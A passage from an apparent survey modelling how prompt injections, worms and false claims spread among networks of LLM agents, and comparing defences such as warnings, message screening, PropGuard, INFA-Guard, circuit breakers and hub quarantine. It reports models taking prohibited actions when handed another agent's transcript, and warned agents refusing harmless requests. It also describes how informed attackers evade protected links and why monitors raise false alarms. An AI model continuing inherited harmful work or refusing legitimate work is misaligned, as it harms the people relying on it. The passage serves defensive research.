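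In simulations of 32 agents, the shape of the network had a limited effect on the outcome. When each agent's total output was fixed, R was 1.2 at every number of contacts tested, but the chance of an outbreak varied between 16% and 28%. The relay message on Microsoft's platform is an extreme case of fixed output. Each agent forwarded it only once, so a hub with a hundred contacts would have spread it no faster than any other agent.

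An operator judging a hub needs to know how many agents actually receive its output, and how often, as well as how many addresses it has. The limit on output doesn't apply to a shared file or a forum post, because writing one takes the same effort however many agents read it.

Links also let agents check their answers against each other, so cutting links can harm the task. Niu and colleagues consider an agent that takes a majority vote of its own answer and its contacts' answers. They calculate that if each answer is right 65% of the time and errors are independent, the agent needs 16 contacts to be right 90% of the time. In a network of 32 agents with a moderate transmission probability, some arrangements of links meet this target without letting errors grow, but none do if agents accept claims twice as readily.

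They didn't test this trade-off with language models, and the calculation probably overstates the benefit of links. Agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the sixteenth opinion adds less than an independent one would. The calculation also implies that, among networks that give every agent enough contacts, R is lowest when each agent has exactly the number it needs. Hubs make outbreaks harder to contain, so a firm that doesn't need them would do better to spread the links evenly.

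### Agents that need to hear something several times

A disease can pass in a single exposure, but some messages persuade an agent only after several of its contacts have repeated them, and then p isn't a fixed number. Baumann and Starnini studied this with 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small open model. They showed each agent a political post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share it.

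An agent's probability of sharing a post depended on both how many of its contacts had shared it and how many contacts it had. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent almost never did. When 20 of 100 had, the same proportion, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven contacts had done so, whereas agents with 152 contacts needed between 12 and 18.

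Three of the four posts could not spread far from a single source. In a network with strong hubs, each needed between 6% and 15% of all agents to share it at the start to reach at least half the population. With fewer, it soon stopped. The fourth post, about the right to own a gun, spread more easily when agents had few contacts. An agent following three accounts had an 82% probability of sharing it after only one of them had, and in a sparse network it spread from under 2% of agents to about 73%.

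If a message needs repetition to spread, an operator who tests one affected agent at a time will measure a p near zero and an R well below 1. The same message could still take over the network if an attacker planted it in a hundred agents at once. *AgentWorm* found a milder version of this effect, in which success rates rose when the same sender tried three times.

The need for repetition also changes the role of hubs. If a hub receives messages from so many agents that a single message rarely influences it, harm enters the hub less easily than the formula predicts. Baumann and Starnini cite earlier studies of Twitter that found highly connected users were less likely to share any given message because more messages competed for their attention. If p in the example network is 0.1 for ordinary agents but only 0.05 for hubs, R falls from 1.54 to 0.87, and outbreaks die out. Nobody has measured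 whether busy agents resist prompt injections better than idle ones in this way, and the answer could matter as much as the number of hubs.

The experiment used one small model, one prompt and four posts. The agents had no memory, and the prompt told them to maximise engagement, so the thresholds won't carry over to an agent that handles invoices. For other agents too, researchers probably can't measure an agent's response with one number of contacts and assume it will be the same with a different number.

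### Channels that everyone reads

A map of links between pairs of agents can miss the most important routes, such as a shared forum that acts as the network's largest hub. Suppose the 1,000 agents in the example network also read one forum, and each affected agent posts there once. Each post reaches 999 other agents, so R exceeds 1 if the chance of catching the harm from a post is just over one in a thousand, however the other links are arranged.

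The chance may well be lower than that in practice. Papadopoulos and colleagues failed to find text that spread through posts alone on their copy of Moltbook. But an operator can't rule out such spread by checking the agents' contact lists, and quarantining the 50 hubs would leave the forum open to the other 950 agents.

Some shared channels exist by accident. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 setups for running agent tests, taken from public software projects. In the default configuration of one, mini-SWE-agent, they started two supposedly separate environments and found that one could read a file served by the other over a shared network. The same attempt failed in Harbor, which gave each environment its own network. Other setups shared website accounts or a results folder, so material could pass even between tests run at different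 times.

The researchers supplied the address themselves, and no agent found the route unaided. Their check therefore showed that the link was possible, not that agents were already using it. An agent that had never used such a route would truthfully leave it out of a report.

### Populations that run one model

The formula treats each transmission as independent of the others. But a text that works on one agent will probably work on others that run the same model with similar instructions. Wu and colleagues note that common model versions and shared prompts can make failures cluster.

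An average p can therefore hide large differences between texts. If one of ten harmful texts affects the model every time and the other nine never do, the average p is 0.1, which gives the example network an R of 1.54. But R is actually 15.4 for the text that works and zero for the rest. An attacker who can test texts in advance on a copy of the model will send the one that works.

Mixing models reduces this risk but doesn't always stop an outbreak. If half the agents, chosen at random, run a model that a given text can't affect, R for that text halves. That is enough to stop an outbreak with p = 0.1, because R falls to 0.77, but not one caused by a text that always works on the other half, because R is still 7.7.

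When agents run different models, Wu and colleagues use a table that records, for each pair of models, how many agents running the second model are affected by one affected agent running the first. The table's largest eigenvalue replaces R. Filling in the table would require measuring every model as both sender and receiver, but they measured only part of one step, which is how often a model continues harmful work that it inherits.

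In 20 scripted scenarios, researchers gave an agent the unfinished transcript of another agent that was about to take a prohibited action and told it to continue. Four models took the action in 40% to 95% of the scenarios, compared with 0 to 5% on ordinary tasks. When the researchers asked directly for the same action, the rate was 10% to 90%. Each model took the action more often with the inherited transcript than when asked directly, and the difference was 45 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

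The figures come from a single run of each scenario, and a model with weakened safeguards wrote the transcripts. They cover a single handover, so they can't show whether the affected agent would pass the harm on. They do give reason not to infer a low p from a model's refusals of direct requests or its good record on ordinary tasks.

### Payloads that change on the way

Text passed between agents can change at every hop, so an R calculated from the first hop can overstate how far the original harm will spread. The directly messaged worm in *AgentWorm* and the causes that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied both changed as they spread. Biological pathogens also mutate, but slowly enough that epidemiologists can often use one value of R for a whole outbreak.

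A transcript may lose its harmful effect suddenly as it is shortened. Wu and colleagues shortened some of their transcripts to about a quarter, a half or three quarters of the text. DeepSeek V4 Flash took the prohibited action in 85% of scenarios with the full transcript and in none of the 60 trials with a shortened one, although it often timed out and didn't recover. A model from the GLM family took the action in 6 of the 22 trials in which the remaining text included a complete tool command, and in none of the other 38. A summary might therefore stop the harm by dropping the command, but might fail to if it kept only the command.

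Changes to a message can also help it spread. If agents produce many versions, the ones that other agents repeat most readily will become the most common. After many hops, an outbreak may therefore have a higher p than the original text had in testing. Nobody has measured how quickly such versions take over in a large network.

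## What can stop an agent from catching or passing on harm, and at what cost?

R grows with the transmission probability, the number of contacts and the length of time an agent stays affected, so a defence has to lower at least one of them. The table lists the main measures and what an operator must know about the links between agents to use each one.

| Measure | What it lowers | What the operator must know about the links |
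|---|---|---|
| Instructions and warnings | p | Nothing |
| Screening messages | p | Every channel that carries messages |
| Cleaning memory and restoring files | Time an agent stays affected | Nothing for one agent, but its links if the operator wants to find the source |
| Cutting a link | Number of contacts | That link |
| Quarantine | Number of contacts, to zero for a time | Every link of that agent |
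| Circuit breaker | Contacts of every agent downstream of a failure | Every link downstream |

The longer an agent carries the harm, the more likely it is to pass it to each of its contacts, even if those contacts never change. If the harm has a 2% chance per round of crossing a given link, the chance that it crosses is 33% over 20 rounds and 10% over 5 rounds. Cleaning agents after 5 rounds instead of 20 therefore lowers that chance by about 70%.

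### Telling agents to be careful

Instructions are the measure that takes the least effort. One paragraph of warning nearly stopped the spread in the "mind virus" tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues. But a wary agent may also refuse legitimate requests, and an experiment on the previous generation of models measured this effect.

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Once the agents had begun a harmless project, the researchers sent one of them an instruction that would blow up the laboratory if another agent carried it out. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of defence and model, using five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

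Two of the defences were standing instructions. One told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the other also told them to act against the spread. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of refusing a malicious request. In the active version, the agent also remembered warning its colleagues. The vaccines described unrelated situations, such as a request to mail away the laboratory's microscope.

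In a second test, the researchers gave single agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87% | 52% |
| Instruction to be wary and resist the spread | 88% | 61% |
| False memory of refusing | 83% | 88% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90% | 88% |

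The instructions made the laboratory safer but also led agents to refuse many harmless requests. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions with either instruction, but its acceptance of unusual but harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with one and 17% with the other. At the lower rate, much of the model's safety came from being less useful.

On average, the false memories had no measurable downside, but they didn't work on every model. GPT-4o mini had explosions in half its runs both with and without the passive version. Both instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, lowering its share of runs without an explosion from 86% to 72% and 67%. An operator therefore has to test a warning again on each new model.

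Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough proxy for cooperation, and they didn't measure how much useful work the laboratory completed. Because they gave all seven agents the same defence, their results can't show how well a few agents with the defence would protect those without it.

### Checking what agents send

An operator might instead ask agents to check their own messages before sending them. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on teams of four agents arranged in a chain, a star with a supervisor at the centre, or a group in which everyone could see every message. They planted a single false claim in the team's work. When they presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix, it ended up in the team's final product in 77% to 100% of undefended runs.

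Self-review kept these disguised claims out of the product in at most 19% of runs, and in under 1% of runs in the star network. Assigning an agent to review was no more reliable. In a separate test of six common frameworks for building agent teams, a planted error reached every agent in five of the frameworks, including in teams that had a reviewer.

Their own defence, which they call a governance layer, is software that intercepts each message before delivery. It uses a small language model to split the message into single claims, such as which version of a library a project needs, and compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass, claims that contradict it fail, and all others count as uncertain.

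In the Speed setting, the layer forwards uncertain claims labelled as unverified. In the Balanced setting, it checks those from agents that summarise or decide for others, and in the Strict setting it checks them all. Each check combines a knowledge base search with a language model's judgement.

If any claim in a message fails, the layer holds the message back and returns it to the sender with the contrary evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed rewrites, the layer deletes the false claims and delivers the rest.

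Xie and colleagues compared the layer with self-review and two existing defences. One is a guard that judges each message as a whole, and the other blocks unapproved routes between agents.

| Defence | False claim kept out | Kept out and product usable | Tokens per usable clean product | Seconds per usable clean product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Guard on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
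| Guard on routes | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Governance layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Governance layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Governance layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

The two guards mostly kept the false claim out by preventing the team from producing anything usable. The governance layer avoided most of this loss because it can delete one claim and deliver the rest of the message. However, its Strict setting used roughly eight times as many tokens as an undefended team, which used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds per run in a related comparison.

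These averages somewhat overstate the layer's protection because they include undisguised false claims, which mostly failed even without a defence. For disguised claims alone, the Speed setting kept out about 86% and the Strict setting about 93%. Protection was weakest in the star network, where each of the three settings kept out a claim disguised as a security fix in 77% of runs, so the additional checks did not help.

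The layer's protection depended on holding messages back. When Xie and colleagues removed that function but left the checks running, the layer used 35,000 tokens per run and kept the false claim out in only 3% of runs, about as often as with no defence.

The governance layer leaves all links unchanged, and only the Balanced setting needs to know which agents are hubs. But the layer must see every message, so it would miss a shared file or an add-on package that never passes through it. It is better suited to false claims than to prompt worms, because it checks statements against known facts and the requirements of the task. It would treat an instruction that contradicts neither as uncertain, and the Speed setting would deliver that instruction with a label.

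General-purpose screening models, which label a text as safe or harmful, were weaker. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on teams in which attackers had tampered with the results that agents received from their tools. Without a defence, 48% of agents ended with a wrong or harmful answer. The share fell to 46% with LlamaGuard and to 20% with Qwen3Guard, the best of the four. Yan and colleagues attribute the limited gains to such models judging one message or reply at a time without tracing where it came from.

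### Finding affected agents and repairing them

INFA-Guard and PropGuard both find affected agents using the communication graph, a record of which agents send messages to which. They mainly shorten the time an agent stays affected and do little to stop it from catching harm.

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a gap in earlier defences, which looked for attackers and ignored the honest agents that attackers had already converted. In its tests, dealing with attackers alone led to higher attack success after three rounds than dealing with both groups, by 11% for attacks through memory and 30% for attacks through tools.

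INFA-Guard follows a conversation round by round. It converts the agents' replies and messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how much each agent's latest reply differs from its previous one. A neural network combines these numbers along the links of the graph, then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is a converted agent.

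INFA-Guard next checks these labels against the graph. Harm can only arrive through a link, so a converted agent must have an affected neighbour. If a converted agent has no suspicious neighbour, INFA-Guard either clears it as a false alarm or labels its most suspicious neighbour as affected too. This rule needs a complete graph. If an agent caught the harm through an unrecorded shared file and has no suspicious neighbour on the graph, INFA-Guard could clear it or blame an innocent neighbour.

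INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least suspicious, and has a language model rewrite the replies of converted agents. Replacement works when all agents are answering the same question, as in these tests. In a firm where agents do different jobs, replacing the payments agent with a copy of the calendar agent would stop the payments.

PropGuard looks further back, using a graph with one point for each agent in each round. Each point stores the agent's reply, incoming messages, memory and tool results. A fast scoring model rates every point from the replies alone and picks the three most suspicious. Starting from each of these, a small language model trained for the task explores neighbouring points, and at each step it chooses one to add or stops.

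A larger model then judges which of the collected points are harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself. PropGuard treats harmful points with no harmful predecessor as the sources. It repairs only those, for example by cleaning the memory or running the tool again, and then reruns every later step that depended on them.

PropGuard can still find the attackers when the scoring model is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, attackers had poisoned some agents' memories, and all three starting points were honest agents that the attackers had influenced. PropGuard still found every attacker by following the messages back. It also flagged one innocent agent, which meant regenerating that agent's reply.

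The table shows the developers' own results for both defences after three rounds on networks with randomly placed links. The teams of agents were small and used GPT-4o mini. Yan and colleagues' most detailed example has eight agents, three of them attackers. A team succeeded if most of its agents answered correctly or, for attacks through tools, resisted the attack.

| Attack through | INFA-Guard: agents with wrong or harmful answers | INFA-Guard: teams that succeeded | PropGuard: agents with wrong or harmful answers | PropGuard: teams that succeeded |
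|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts (general-knowledge questions) | 59% → 23% | 42% → 77% | 45% → 18% | 55% → 83% |
| Tool results | 68% → 2% | 33% → 98% | 48% → 7% | 52% → 97% |
| Memory | 38% → 6% | 63% → 97% | 46% → 8% | 53% → 93% |

Some of the remaining wrong answers may be ordinary mistakes. The comparison between the two defences is less certain. When Yan and colleagues ran INFA-Guard, 18% of agents still gave wrong or harmful answers after attacks through tools, while its developers reported 2%. After attacks through memory, the figures were 12% and 6%. The two papers also report different rates for undefended agents, so their tests weren't identical, and each group found its own method best overall.

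INFA-Guard also worked on larger networks without retraining. After three rounds, it lowered the share of agents with wrong or harmful answers from 21% to 9% among 20 agents and from 17% to 9% among 50. It increased token use by less than 10%.

Both defences need the graph, full message logs and, for training, labelled examples of attacks. INFA-Guard has to observe at least one round before it can act, and in most of the tests PropGuard acted only after the third round. Neither can recall an email or a payment that an agent has already sent, and rerunning the later steps could send it twice.

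Delay also leaves more to repair. Xie and colleagues planted an error in a team's work and found that the team had built up one round of contaminated material when they corrected it at the second step, and almost four rounds when they corrected it at the sixth.

An operator can clean an agent without a map of its connections by restoring its memory and instruction files from a trusted copy. Restarting the agent isn't enough, since the text planted by *AgentWorm* survived five restarts. Restoring the files also erases whatever the agent has legitimately learned since the copy was made. If a neighbour or shared folder still holds the harmful text, the agent may soon read it again.

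### Cutting links and halting agents

Cutting links can stop harm quickly, but the agents lose the useful content too. In tests on small teams, Yan and colleagues compared PropGuard, which repairs the harmful parts of the graph, with a version that removes them. Removal lowered team success from 97% to 87% for attacks through tools, from 93% to 85% for attacks through memory and from 83% to 77% for attacks through prompts. It also raised the share of agents with wrong or harmful answers by three to four percentage points.

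Cutting links at random lowers R by the share of links removed, so cutting a tenth of them reduces R no more than lowering p by a tenth would. Cutting links becomes worthwhile when the operator knows which links the harm is spreading through or could spread through next.

Quarantine is the only measure here that can fully stop an agent from both catching harm and passing it on, and it does so by stopping the agent's shared work. It fails if the operator overlooks a link, and it doesn't clean the agent, which may start spreading the harm again as soon as it returns.

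A circuit breaker extends quarantine to every agent that depends on the faulty one. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) presents one for financial firms. Each agent's configuration file declares which other agents it relies on, and software builds a map from these declarations. When an agent fails a safety test, the software halts every agent that uses its output, directly or through other agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that this halts every agent downstream of the failure and no others.

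The proof applies to the map, which may differ from the real network. The circuit breaker won't stop an agent that reads another agent's files without declaring it.

In a simulation of 17 agents, the agent that managed trade execution failed, and the circuit-breaker software halted six others and left ten running. The halted agents included one that monitored the firm's trading limits and one that raised an alert when a limit was breached. A circuit breaker can therefore switch off a firm's alarms just when something has gone wrong, unless the firm has arranged a substitute.

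The method also assumes that dependencies run one way. Agents that reply to each other form loops, which Narayanan and Nagaraj handle by treating each pass through the loop as a separate step. But if most agents in an office exchange messages, almost every agent eventually becomes downstream of every other, and one failure would halt nearly the whole network.

### The cost of false alarms

Quarantine and circuit breakers can only be as effective as the alarm that triggers them. Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor compares an agent's recent written reasoning with a baseline recorded when the agent passed its tests, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a threshold. Narayanan and Nagaraj aimed for false alarms on at most 5% of healthy agents in the highest risk class.

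About 90% of the healthy agents crossed the threshold when it was set by a common method, which splits the baseline into two equal halves and measures how much they normally differ. The baseline held 500 samples and the live window only 100, so the live average varied more than the average of either half. Calculating the threshold with the real sample sizes solved the problem in the simulation. A firm that skipped this step could halt most of its healthy agents.

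When few agents are affected, even a 5% false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 agents in a network of 1,000 are affected and the monitor catches 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 healthy agents, so roughly 85% of the flagged agents are healthy. Quarantining all the flagged agents would disrupt far more work than the harm might, and a circuit breaker would also stop everything downstream of each one.

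Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore separate the alarm from the quarantine. An agent that crosses the threshold keeps working while a person reviews a sample of its reasoning. The software quarantines it only if it exceeds one and a half times the threshold or the alarm lasts too long. This saves work, but an agent that is truly affected can keep passing harm to its contacts during the review.

The rules are stricter about model updates. When a provider releases a new version of an agent's underlying model, the rules suspend the agent until it passes its tests again, because the old baseline no longer applies. If all of a firm's agents run on one model, an update could suspend them all at once.

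### What partial protection does to R

Every defence above except quarantine let some harm through in at least one test. Such partial protection still lowers R, and the reduction is easy to calculate if the operator chooses the treated agents at random.

Let f be the share of agents that the operator treats. Let c be a treated agent's chance of catching the harm and d its chance of passing it on, each as a fraction of an untreated agent's chance. A chain of transmission continues through a treated agent only if the agent both catches the harm and passes it on, so the two fractions multiply:

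new R = R × [1 − f × (1 − c × d)]

In the example network of 950 ordinary agents and 50 hubs, R was 1.54 at p = 0.1. The table shows how many agents the operator must treat to bring R down to 1.

| A treated agent's chance of catching the harm | Its chance of passing the harm on | Share of agents to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Any | 35% |
| Half as high | Half as high | 47% |
| Half as high | Unchanged | 70% |
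| Two thirds as high | Unchanged | More than 100%: R is still 1.03 if all are treated |

A weak defence can therefore fail even if every agent has it. The asymptomatic carriers described in *AgentWorm* count as untreated in the formula, because they both catch the worm and pass it on.

Xie and colleagues provide one of the few direct estimates of how much a defence lowers transmission, using a spreading model fitted to their agent teams' message logs. In the star network, the chance that a false claim crossed a link in one round was 0.42 without a defence, 0.07 with the Speed setting and 0.04 with the Strict setting. The share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 80% without a defence to 18% with Speed and 4% with Strict.

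Those teams had four agents and ran for a short time. In the example network, if each affected agent had one round to pass the claim on, these rates would give an R of 6.5 without a defence, 1.08 with the Speed setting and 0.62 with the Strict setting. With two rounds, even the Strict setting would give an R of 1.2. In the fitted model, too, the claim could still spread slowly under every setting, so the final shares were small partly because the runs ended so soon. In a large network with hubs, the strictest screening would need to be combined with fast cleaning.

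## Which agents should be protected first when the connections are known?

A complete and correct map of the links between its agents helps an operator only if the operator can't protect every agent.

### When nobody needs a map

The one-paragraph warning that nearly stopped the "mind viruses" takes almost no resources to add. If every agent can have a warning that good, it doesn't matter which agents are hubs. Stronger defences can have the same effect. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections succeeded in 31% of attempts through messages between agents and 43% through tool results. Four defences in the software around the models cut the overall success rate to 4.2%. In the example network of 950 ordinary agents with 4 contacts each and 50 hubs with 40 each, R is 4.8 when p is 0.31 and 0.65 when p is 0.042. At the lower rate, outbreaks die out wherever they start.

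Wong and Tai (2026), in *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks*, compared isolating the most-connected computers with protecting every computer. They simulated ordinary malware, not AI agents, on hub-dominated networks where a cleaned computer could be reinfected. With weak defences, about 95% of computers ended up infected. Isolating the 5% with the most connections lowered this to 60–70%. Antivirus software on every computer, which cut the infection rate to a fifth and more than doubled the recovery rate, lowered it to 20–30%.

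So a good measure that reaches everyone can work better than a strict measure aimed at a few. But agents often belong to many operators, and each can add a warning only to its own. Reid and colleagues point out that no shared identity or audit system spans organisations, so one firm can't check what another has installed. If operators covering a random 30% of the example network protected their agents completely, R at p = 0.1 would still be 1.08. An agreement with the few firms that run the hubs might lower R more.

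Another reason to protect only selected agents is that screening messages uses extra tokens. In tests by Xie and colleagues, a team with the strictest screening used about eight times as many tokens as an undefended team, which an operator might accept for 20 agents but not for 1,000.

A warning can also stop working. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* found that standing instructions fail because attackers manipulate the same text that contains them. The "mind virus" warning held up better. But any wording that defeats a shared warning will probably work on every agent that runs the same model, whereas quarantining a hub works regardless of the wording.

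In an emergency there may be no time to treat every agent. In the example network, targeted protection means treating 21 agents, while random protection means treating 351. If one technician needs ten minutes to reset each agent, targeted protection takes three and a half hours and random protection takes more than two days.

### Hubs against random choice

R can be written as a sum over agents, in which an agent with k contacts contributes k × (k − 1):

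R = p × [sum of k × (k − 1) over unprotected agents] ÷ [sum of k over all agents]

Protected agents remain in the lower sum because links still lead to them, and harm that crosses those links goes no further.

In the example network, each hub adds 40 × 39 = 1,560 to the upper sum and each ordinary agent adds 4 × 3 = 12. The upper sum is 89,400 and the lower sum is 5,800, so R is 1.54 at p = 0.1. To bring R below 1, the operator must cut the upper sum by more than 31,400, to less than 58,000. Protecting a hub removes 1,560, so protecting 21 hubs is enough. Random protection cuts the upper sum in proportion to the share of agents protected, so the operator would have to protect just over 35% of all agents.

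| p | R without protection | Agents to protect at random | Hubs to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.54 | 35% | 21 (2.1% of agents) |
| 0.2 | 3.08 | 68% | 39 (3.9%) |
| 0.5 | 7.71 | 87% | 50 (5%) |

Random protection works here mainly because it includes some hubs. Among 351 randomly chosen agents, about 18 will be hubs, and protecting them accounts for 87% of the reduction in R. Above p = 0.51, protecting all 50 hubs is no longer enough, and the operator must protect ordinary agents as well.

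The contrast is greater in networks where the largest hubs keep growing as agents join. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, showed that random protection cannot stop outbreaks in such networks even when it covers an unrealistically large share of the population. For one standard family of these networks, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the share to protect, starting with the best connected, as roughly

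exp[−2 ÷ (m × λ)]

where m is the smallest number of contacts any member has and λ is the spreading rate. With m = 3 and λ = 0.2, this is under 4%. The formula is an approximation, and the shares needed in practice can be larger. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* estimated a threshold of about 16% from simulations of the same family. In *Optimal Strategies to Contain and Prevent the Spread of Diseases* (2026), protecting the best-connected 20% of a simulated population made outbreaks more than ten times smaller than protecting a random 20%. That result held in networks where the same groups recurred across several kinds of contact.

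These are models of diseases and computers, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) provides some evidence from language-model agents that read each other's shared work. The three largest spreaders affected 19, 16 and 12 others directly, and each was the most-read agent in its run. Two of the three were also among the agents affected at the start, so they had more time to spread the harm. The paper suggests screening the output of the most-read agents first. These observations support that suggestion but don't test it.

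An operator should protect more than 21 hubs. With 21, R is 0.98, and an outbreak that starts at an ordinary agent can still affect up to about 16 agents on average. With 30, R is 0.73 and the average is about 2. The nine extra hubs also provide some margin if p is higher than the operator thought.

Wong and Tai found a similar pattern when they varied the number of isolated computers. Isolating 1% or 2% of them changed almost nothing, 3% delayed the outbreak, and larger shares also lowered its peak. Their default malware had about an 85% chance of crossing a link before the infected computer recovered. At that probability, protecting every hub in the example network would still leave an R of about 1.7, so it isn't surprising that isolating 5% failed to end the outbreak. They didn't compare their results with isolating the same number of randomly chosen computers, so we can't tell from the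 simulation how much of the benefit came from choosing well.

### When the rankings disagree

The simplest way to rank agents is by their number of contacts. The operator can instead rank each agent by the number of pairs of agents whose shortest connection runs through it. A third ranking uses the largest eigenvalue, the growth factor that determines whether an outbreak can grow on a particular map. *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links* defines an agent's importance as the proportion by which this eigenvalue falls when the agent is removed.

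Suppose a firm has ten sales agents that all exchange messages with one another, and eight finance agents that do the same. A go-between agent exchanges messages with three agents in each team. The largest eigenvalue of this network is 9.11.

| Agent | Contacts | Pairs connected through it | Fall in largest eigenvalue if protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-between | 6 | 80 | 0.11 |
| Sales agent linked to the go-between | 10 | 21 | 1.04 |
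| Other sales agent | 9 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Finance agent linked to the go-between | 8 | 18 | Under 0.01 |
| Other finance agent | 7 | 0 | Under 0.01 |

The go-between ranks last by contacts, first by paths and eleventh of 19 by eigenvalue. The best ranking depends on p. At p = 0.9, an outbreak that starts in sales reaches nearly all 19 agents. Protecting the go-between limits it to the ten sales agents, whereas protecting a sales agent still leaves 18 affected. At p = 0.1, the same outbreak affects about three agents on average and rarely crosses to finance. Protecting the go-between spares about 0.2 agents on average, while protecting a sales agent linked to the go-between spares about 0.5.

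Agents that connect groups matter most when harm would spread through any group it enters. *Immunization of networks with non-overlapping community structure* (2018) notes that protecting nodes that link communities can confine a disease to the community where it starts, and found that the success of its methods depended heavily on how separate the communities were. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) highlights "bridge hubs", which link one community to many others. A firm's shared scheduling assistant could be a bridge hub.

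The eigenvalue ranking has a different weakness, which is that it concentrates on the part of the network where harm grows fastest. The finance agents therefore score close to zero, even though finance could sustain its own outbreak at p = 0.2. An operator using this ranking would have to recalculate it after choosing each agent to protect, and the finance agents would rise as sales became safer. Still, *Network connectivity during mergers and growth* (2011) cites earlier work in which removing the nodes ranked highest by this measure broke up a network faster than removing those with the most contacts.

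Neither ranking by paths nor splitting the network into clusters beats counting contacts in every network. *Immunization of networks with community structure* (2009) describes counting contacts as very efficient in networks dominated by hubs, and ranking by paths as better in some others. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) reports that splitting the network into clusters of about equal size can work as well as protecting hubs, with fewer doses.

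A full map also shows which agents the hubs link to, which affects how many hubs need protection in the example network. If the 50 hubs linked only to one another, the operator would have to protect 38 of them at p = 0.1, instead of 21. If they linked only to ordinary agents, none would need protection.

### Protecting links and messages instead of agents

An operator can also leave every agent running and watch the most important links between them. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, rank links by how much damage a false message on each would do. Their main test used a simulated customer-service team whose agents looked up records, checked policy and approved or denied requests. They measured a link's importance by replacing its messages with plausible false ones and counting the cases the team had decided correctly before but now got wrong. The most damaging 20% of links accounted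 for 59% of the successful attacks.

MESA has to find those links without any attack data. It averages eight rankings, six of them based on the map of connections. For the other two, it removes each link or blanks out its messages in harmless trial runs, and records how far the team's accuracy falls.

Watching the top 10% of links by this score covered 33.9% of successful attacks. Random choice covered 15.5%, and choosing links with perfect knowledge of the attack results would have covered 39.6%. The six map-based rankings alone covered 16.9%, barely more than random choice. In these small teams, a correct map was therefore almost useless without information about which links the work depended on.

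Unlike the hub rule, MESA lowers a link's score when the agents at either end have many contacts, on the grounds that a well-connected agent can compare messages from several sources. This addresses the harm from a single false message, which is greatest when the receiver has no other source. The hub rule addresses worms, which benefit from a hub's many outgoing links. An operator worried about both harms would need both rankings.

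With a detector that checked messages against the receiver's other evidence, watching the 20% of links that MESA ranked highest prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for a random 20% and 34.0% for all links. The team decided 93.3% of unattacked cases correctly when the detector watched MESA's links and 90.9% when it watched every link, because it also blocked some honest messages. Watching only MESA's links therefore prevented nearly as many attacks as watching every link, but about two-thirds of attacks succeeded either way.

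The advantage was smaller in software teams whose agents read the same specification and in debates whose agents had the same question. Every network had five to seven agents, so "10% of links" often meant one or two links.

Chidichimo removed individual messages from what an agent reads. In 1,670 simulated conversations, he had planted messages that led an agent to break a rule, such as by turning off an audit log. The agent broke the rule in 93% of reruns with the full conversation. Removing the group of messages his method selected lowered this to 6%. Removing only the most influential message lowered it to 45%, and removing an equal number of random messages lowered it to 88%.

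The difference between 45% and 6% also matters for choosing which agents to protect. Two hubs that relay the same material to the same readers can both rank low when judged one at a time, like the interchangeable messages behind the false travel claim, because harm can still spread through one when the other is protected. An operator should therefore test groups of agents together.

### An attacker who knows the rule

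If a defender always protects the best-connected agents, an attacker who knows this can start elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested this on the sparsest of their networks, where the defender protected two links and the attacker corrupted three. An attacker who knew the ranking but not which links were protected attacked the top three and succeeded 9.2% of the time. An attacker who also knew which links were protected attacked the next three and succeeded 58.3% of the time, slightly more than the 55.0% against a defender who chose at random.

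Choosing two links at random from the top four before each run lowered the informed attacker's success rate, but only to 47.8%, and raised the other attacker's to 12.8%. With so few links, a defender can do little to hide its choice.

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks*, look for the best fixed set of network members to block when the attacker can see which are blocked and then picks its starting points among the rest. The exact problem is too hard to solve at scale, so they approximate the attacker's reach by counting the members within one link of a starting point. An optimiser then finds the set of blocked members that minimises this estimate.

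On artificial networks of 64 members with a few strong hubs, ranking by contacts or by paths did about as well as the optimiser. The optimiser beat every ranking on networks without strong hubs, and it also did better on real networks. In a friendship network of 1,858 people, the defender blocked 400 and the attacker chose 30 starting points. When the optimiser could block only the 400 best-connected people, which amounts to ranking by contacts, the harm reached about 189 people. When it could choose its 400 from the 639 best-connected, the harm reached 133, or 30% fewer. The wider choice increased the calculation time from seven seconds to almost ten minutes, which matters little unless the outbreak is already under way.

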